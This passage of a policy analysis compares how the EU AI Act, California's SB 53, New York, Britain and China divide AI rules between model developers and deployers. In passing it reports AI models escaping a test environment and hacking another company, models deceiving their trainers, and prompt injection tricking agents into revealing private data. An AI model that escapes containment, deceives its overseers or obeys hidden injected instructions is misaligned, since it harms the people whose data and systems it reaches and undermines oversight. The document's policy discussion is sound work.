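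However, rules on the leading developers may only delay misuse. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Both open models come from Chinese companies, which a British or American law could not easily control. Once criminals can download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's safeguards won't stop them.

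A delay of a few months can still help, because software companies can use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable ones. It helps less against biological weapons, because preparing for an unknown disease usually takes much longer than fixing a program.

### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The harm came from a test rather than a customer's product, so a rule on deployers such as hospitals or banks would not have applied.

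*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes other ways a developer could cause harm without selling anything. A foreign government might steal the developer's methods and build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A model might learn to deceive the people training it. Some early experiments suggest this kind of deception is possible, though researchers disagree about whether models would behave the same way outside the experiments.

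*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, suggests requiring frontier developers to protect their models against theft. Developers already have a good reason to do this, since frontier models are expensive to train, but they have much less reason to consider what a theft would cost other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and better security would cost $300 million and reduce the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The developer would save only $200 million on average, so it wouldn't buy the better security, even though society as a whole would save $1.2 billion.

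Existing law covers some harms of this kind. A developer that uses its own model to trade shares must follow the same market rules as other traders, and someone harmed by an escaped model could sue the developer for negligence. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster. The case for new duties is therefore strongest for precautions, such as properly isolating a model during tests.

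### One fault in many products

If many hospitals use software based on the same model, and that model mixes up two drugs, they may all be exposed to the same error. But sharing a model can also make it less likely that any hospital has a faulty one. Suppose ten hospitals use AI and each model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the hospitals use ten unrelated models, there is a 65% chance that at least one hospital has a faulty model, but only one chance in ten billion that they all do. If they share a single model, there is only a 10% chance of a fault, but it would affect all ten hospitals. On average, one hospital is affected in either case.

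If ten hospitals rely on the same model, a flaw in it can make them all fail at once, which is usually worse than ten failures at different times because patients can't go to another hospital. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists simultaneous failure among the risks of using one or a few models throughout the economy. Attackers can also exploit a shared model, since a trick that works on it may work on many of the products that use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing private information. A flawed model can also damage its successors if the developer uses it to build or check them.

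Models from different companies may share faults too, because they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. A hospital that switched to a second supplier could be less safe than it thought. To find shared faults, a regulator would have to give the same cases to several models and compare their mistakes, because making each developer test its own model would not reveal them.

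Shared faults are a reason to regulate widely used models, which may not be the most capable ones. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The software's only purpose was to protect computers from attack. A law on shared faults should therefore cover an old, less capable model that thousands of firms rely on before a highly capable one with few customers.

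Rules could use a threshold based on the number of commercial users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss this option in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a review for California's governor, but warn that developers, especially those that publish their models' weights, may not know how many users they have.

### If a few developers dominate

Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. Training a model is very expensive, but answering one more request costs little. If training costs $1 billion and each request costs 0.1 cents to answer, a developer that answers a trillion requests has an average cost of 0.2 cents per request. A rival that answers a tenth as many has an average cost of 1.1 cents, so the larger company can undercut it. Scarce computing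 power, data and talent also make it hard for new companies to enter.

A dominant developer could charge too much, or favour its own medical software over competing products built on its model. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access for customers, and quality standards that include safety and reliability. They also want competition authorities to keep the market open to new companies.

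So far the market has not developed that way, since customers can often switch between developers. High training costs matter less when every developer must keep paying them to stay competitive. Vipra and Korinek themselves expected strong competition among less capable models. There is little need for price regulation unless most customers come to depend on one supplier.

Vipra and Korinek warn that competing developers may rush to release products and spend less on safety research, whereas a company with a large market share may take more account of the risks. A government that broke up a dominant developer to lower prices might therefore still need safety rules, perhaps stricter ones.

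### Dangerous models that aren't general

A model can be dangerous without being general. In an experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite, researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A specialised model for designing viruses could be dangerous in a similar way, even if it could do nothing else.

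Conversely, a small language model that runs on a phone might help people in every industry summarise messages and translate menus, but contain too little information to help anyone make a weapon. It has the many different uses that Lipsey and Carlaw's third criterion requires. A safety regulator should worry more about the virus model, even though it has very few uses.

Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless exclude specialised models from their definition of frontier AI. They reason that the harm from a model built to make germs more virulent is intentional or at least foreseeable, so a more targeted law would suit such models better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also defines frontier AI by its general capabilities, but says the rules may need to cover particularly dangerous narrow systems too.

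Generality makes a model's dangers harder to foresee. A developer that trains a model on broad data doesn't choose every ability the model acquires. A model that learns to write programs may also learn to break into networks, so its developer has more to test for than the developer of a chess program. But this difficulty depends on the range of the model's abilities rather than on how many industries use it. The developer has as much reason to look for dangerous abilities when training ends, before the model has any users, as it does once the model is widely used.

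A law could instead be based on the hazard, as boiler codes and the laser standard are. It could require anyone whose model can design dangerous viruses to control access to the model, whatever else it can do.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Legislators who want to cover only frontier models often set a threshold for the computing used in training, commonly 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, says this figure has no strong technical basis. No model had crossed it when the White House first used it in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to cross it by 2030.

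Such a threshold can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build one while staying below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computing power when the model answers questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that was better at programming and mathematics than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear what to count, such as whether to include the computing wasted when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.

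A law could apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. In their example, a developer would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general AI models. Its duties could then extend to everything risky it does, including how it protects its secrets and vets its employees. A model-layer rule instead attaches to a particular model, but both kinds of rule bind developers whatever their customers do.

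One argument for rules on developers compares AI with medicines and banking. Regulators approve each medicine separately because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise banks themselves, because a bank's mistake can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models and have to defend them against new attacks.

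The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found, whether they came from a new model or a change to an old one. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour some form of transparency but don't settle how strict the duties should be. The possibilities they describe go as far as constant inspection, as at nuclear plants.

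Their case against relying on rules for users does draw on the idea of a general-purpose technology. Following Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, they say that such technologies bring economic benefits mainly when many people experiment with new uses. Rules on users can discourage this. Under a Texas bill from 2025, they argue, an employer might have needed to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a reason to write rules on users carefully, and perhaps to prefer rules on developers where either would work, but it doesn't show that developers need new rules. Developers may also pass the cost of any rules on to the same users.

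One objection to the proposal is that a developer could split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in other fields, such as banking. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

Small developers are a bigger problem. Bommasani and colleagues had concluded a few weeks earlier that generic thresholds based on the developer were "generally undesirable". A fairly small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a huge company from another industry might be covered when it is only trying out AI. The $1 billion test largely avoids covering such huge companies because it counts only spending on advanced AI, but it may still miss a small developer like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan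 accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

It would also miss a laboratory with a $20 million budget that built a model for designing viruses. Even a company that spent $2 billion on such a model would probably be exempt, because the test counts only research meant to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

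More usefully, Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that suits the law's purpose. If the purpose is to find out what the largest developers are doing, annual spending is a sensible choice, since a company knows its budget before it trains a model. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, test results are more relevant, but they come later and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

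A law could require developers that spend heavily to test their models and report the results, and could impose stricter duties on any developer, large or small, whose model produces a dangerous result. Large developers could not then avoid regulation by skipping the tests.

### Which harms belong to whom?

Rules on frontier developers would leave many harms to other laws. Maldonado notes that rules on discrimination and surveillance apply to the use of a system rather than its development. Vipra and Korinek, like Williamson, want such rules to be the same for AI and humans.

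The table gives the main duty to whoever can best prevent each harm, though criminals would remain responsible for their crimes. A developer that also runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health, would have the deployer's duties too.

| Harm | Main duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone attack a network or make a weapon | Developer | It can test the model and add safeguards before release |
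| A model escapes during testing, or a thief copies it | Developer | No deployer is involved |
| A model deceives its users | Developer | The behaviour comes from training, and users can rarely detect it |
| A dominant supplier overcharges or shuts out rivals | Developer | It sets the prices and decides who gets access |
| A model confuses two drugs in many hospitals | Both | The developer can correct the model, and hospitals can catch and report errors |
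| A model makes biased loan recommendations | Both | The developer can test for bias that every lender would inherit, but the bank knows its applicants and sets the cut-off |
| A web page tricks an agent into revealing private data | Both | The developer can make the model harder to trick, and the deployer decides what data the agent can reach |
| An employer uses AI for unlawful surveillance | Deployer | It decides whom to watch and why |
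| A hospital's program uses an outdated list of medicines | Deployer | Only the hospital can keep its list up to date |

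## How do current laws divide rules between models and uses?

Lawmakers have used four main criteria to decide which AI developers have legal duties: how general a model is, how much computing went into training it, how capable it is, and how large the developer is. The EU and California combine several of these. British law uses none of them, and China's rules depend mainly on what a company offers to the public. All of these governments also have rules for particular uses or sectors.

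### Generality in the EU's AI Act

Of these laws, only the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties based on generality alone. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems.

The definition sets no minimum number of tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls a precise list of tasks unfeasible and uses the amount of computing in training as a rough guide. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb,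 training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a billion-parameter model would reach 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens.

The computing threshold is only indicative, and there are exceptions above and below it. A model trained with ten times that much computing isn't general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the act according to them.

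The EU's test resembles Lipsey and Carlaw's third criterion, many different uses, but it is based on a model's capabilities rather than its actual uses. A language model counts from the day its developer puts it on the EU market, even if it has no customers. The test doesn't require that the technology still be improving, that most of the economy use it, or that it have led to other inventions. A weather model that farms, airlines and insurers all relied on would fail the test because it does only one thing.

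The EU also applies its test to each model, whereas the best candidate for a general-purpose technology is a body of knowledge. But the Commission defines a model as starting with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and including anything the same developer later makes from that run. A developer that releases five versions from one run therefore has continuing duties for one model, which avoids some of the difficulty of regulating versions that last only about a year.

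The developer, which the act calls the provider, must keep technical documents for regulators and tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU need a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

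### The extra duties for systemic risk

The EU's heaviest duties on developers apply only to general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The effect must also be able to spread through the supply chain.

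Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers must address. These duties also apply to open-source developers.

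The act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One of the criteria is reach, which the act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For models that run AI agents, the Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

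A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but has to supply the evidence.

A frontier AI developer can't win an exemption from the EU's duties by pointing to its model's safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of complying with those duties. Under the American laser standard, by contrast, the casing around a laser affects which rules apply. The EU's stricter approach seems reasonable, since users keep finding ways around AI models' safeguards.

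The threshold may be out of date. The Commission says that the standard for "most advanced" changes over time, but the 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. If the figure stays, this tier will cover more and more models well behind the frontier, unless their developers contest the classification.

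It is also unclear how far the act would cover harm before a model's release, such as an accident with a test model that never went on sale. Under Recital 97, in the act's preamble, the definition should not cover models that a developer is using only for research and development before putting them on the market. Yet the Commission expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks throughout a model's life, starting with the main training run.

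### When does a modifier become a developer?

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses computing as a guide, and the modification has to take more than a third as much as the original training.

For example, if the original model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

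A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its triage notes will use far less than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The Commission says that few modifications now meet this threshold and that it is mainly meant for future ones. A company that meets it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

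The one-third figure could miss the modifications that most worry safety researchers, because someone can strip out a model's safeguards with very little compute. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as decisive, so a modifier might reasonably believe it has no duties.

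### The EU's rules on uses

Most of the AI Act's rules on uses apply whether or not the system contains a general-purpose model. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions. Its examples of high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. These rules apply across sectors. AI safety components in products such as surgical robots are also high-risk, and for these the act works alongside sectoral law.

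A rule on a use can put duties on a supplier. The newest ban, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies from December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the supplier hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose.

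The same law postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply in August 2026. Rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and lending, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

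The EU is enforcing its rules for AI models well before most of its rules for high-risk uses. A developer whose model goes into a CV-sorting program already has to document the model, but the program's maker won't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

The 2026 law also shifted some responsibility back to sectoral law. Machinery containing AI will mainly come under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit how parts of the AI Act apply where sectoral law protects people equally well. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the Commission must specify those cases by August 2027.

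The division between models and uses also affects who enforces the rules. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models. It also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so one regulator can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. National authorities supervise most other systems and the organisations that deploy them.

### The first months of enforcement

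On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

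New transparency rules took effect on the same day. Companies have to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to an AI chatbot. Suppliers of generative AI also have to mark its output in a way that computers can detect, although systems already on the market had four more months to meet this last requirement.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

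Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies and said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

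In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The requests show that the Commission is using its powers and distinguishes between the two tiers. It asked many companies about copyright, and asked developers of the most advanced models about theft and outside testing. A hospital or bank could not have answered most of these questions.

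Requests for information don't show whether the rules make models safer. A request can reveal that a developer has a security plan, but someone has to test the plan to find out whether it works. Uuk describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing or test results.

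The July hack by OpenAI's models was an early test of incident reporting. Brando Benifei, one of the act's main negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the act, so the complaint may be about timing.

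The same Yicai article says that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU might therefore enforce its rules on models better than its rules on uses simply because one office handles the models. The results of the two approaches will be hard to compare until the high-risk rules have applied for some time.

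### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

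All developers of such models must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The large developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

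The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. A model that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would not meet this definition.

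Because the thresholds differ, the same model can face different rules in different places. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall into the EU's systemic-risk tier but outside California's SB 53. At 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would come under both laws, but a developer with $100 million in revenue would avoid California's heaviest duties. The EU has no such exemption for smaller companies.

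New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

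Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on frontier models or one that overrides the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

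In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, preferring to rely on existing agencies. If Congress blocked the state rules without passing its own rules for developers, the United States could lose its main rules on models and keep its rules on uses. That may now be less likely. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

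States also regulate uses directly, including across sectors. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers in every industry from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring.

Utah provides an example of sectoral regulation. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes a state-approved trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

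These conditions depend on the medicine and the system's record with patients, and no computing threshold could replace them. The pilot shows that sectoral regulation can loosen rules as well as tighten them, since the state is allowing something that normally requires a doctor. But if an update to the underlying model made the system worse after the 500th patient, a weekly sample might not reveal it for some time.

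### The United Kingdom

Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government said it would regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles were not legally binding, so their effect depends on the powers each regulator already has.

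The UK's medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, and its data protection regulator deals with AI that processes personal information. Parliament has also passed laws for particular uses. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, whatever kind of model controls them.

British law has no general computing threshold for AI developers. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models but relies on developers' cooperation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not yet passed them into law.

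On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, warns that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

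The statement creates no legal duties. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. If Britain later made disclosure and independent checks compulsory for frontier developers, it would be adding rules on models to its sectoral system because of the danger of losing control of AI, not because AI has many uses.

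### China

China regulates AI through rules on particular applications. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic media in January 2023, and those on generative AI services in August 2023. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, proposed rules for AI companions.

The separate sets of rules share several tools. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the security of those services and register their algorithms with the regulator. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video. A video app that both recommends and generates clips comes under several sets of rules, but it can use the same registry and labels for all of them.

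The generative AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover a consumer chatbot but not a factory's use of the same model only for its own designs. The draft rules on AI companions would also require a security assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

In practice, the rules on services also affect the underlying models. Under a 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, companies had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The service had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose a registered one, so the developer of a popular foundation model had a strong reason to register it, even if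 the developer offered no chatbot.

### The triggers compared

| Jurisdiction | What triggers duties on developers | Main duties on developers | Rules on uses or sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Generality, with 10²³ operations as a guide | Documents, copyright policy, summary of training content | Banned practices, high-risk uses, product laws |
| EU, systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The same |
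| California | Foundation model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, publication, incident reports | State laws on matters such as discrimination |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Safety plans, incident reports | State and city laws on matters such as hiring |
| US federal law | No general trigger | None specific to frontier models | Existing agencies, such as the FDA for medical devices |
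| UK | No general trigger | Voluntary testing | Existing regulators, laws on uses such as self-driving cars |
| China | A service to the public, with more duties if it could influence opinion | Registration, security assessment, labels | Separate rules for each kind of application |

### The reasons lawmakers give

Only the EU cites something close to general-purpose status as a reason for regulating developers. The European Commission's *Recital 101* says developers have a "particular role and responsibility" because their models may form the basis of many downstream systems. This resembles the linking premise, but the recital adds that companies building on a model have to understand it, both to make their products work and to meet their own legal duties, and that the developer has the information they need.

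That reasoning supports a duty to share information, but it doesn't explain the EU's other rules on developers. The Commission justifies the copyright duties on the grounds that training data contains a vast amount of possibly copyrighted material. The heaviest duties are meant to address systemic risks, which "result from particularly high capabilities", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the text. The recital also mentions a model's reach, so wide use can matter, but because it could increase the model's impact rather than because it is a sign of future growth.

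California's legislature gave similar reasons for SB 53. In its findings, it praised what foundation models could do for medicine, wildfire forecasting and the economy, but it justified the new duties by the possibility that advanced models could help with hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control. It added that models from smaller companies may one day pose the same risks and require further laws. The stated aims of China's generative AI rules include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology.

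The EU's reason for requiring model developers to share information also applies to narrow models. Companies that build on a model that only reads chest X-rays need the same information, but such a model wouldn't meet the EU's test for generality. The AI Act covers this case in its high-risk rules, which require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will provide. For medical devices, that duty is due to apply from August 2028.
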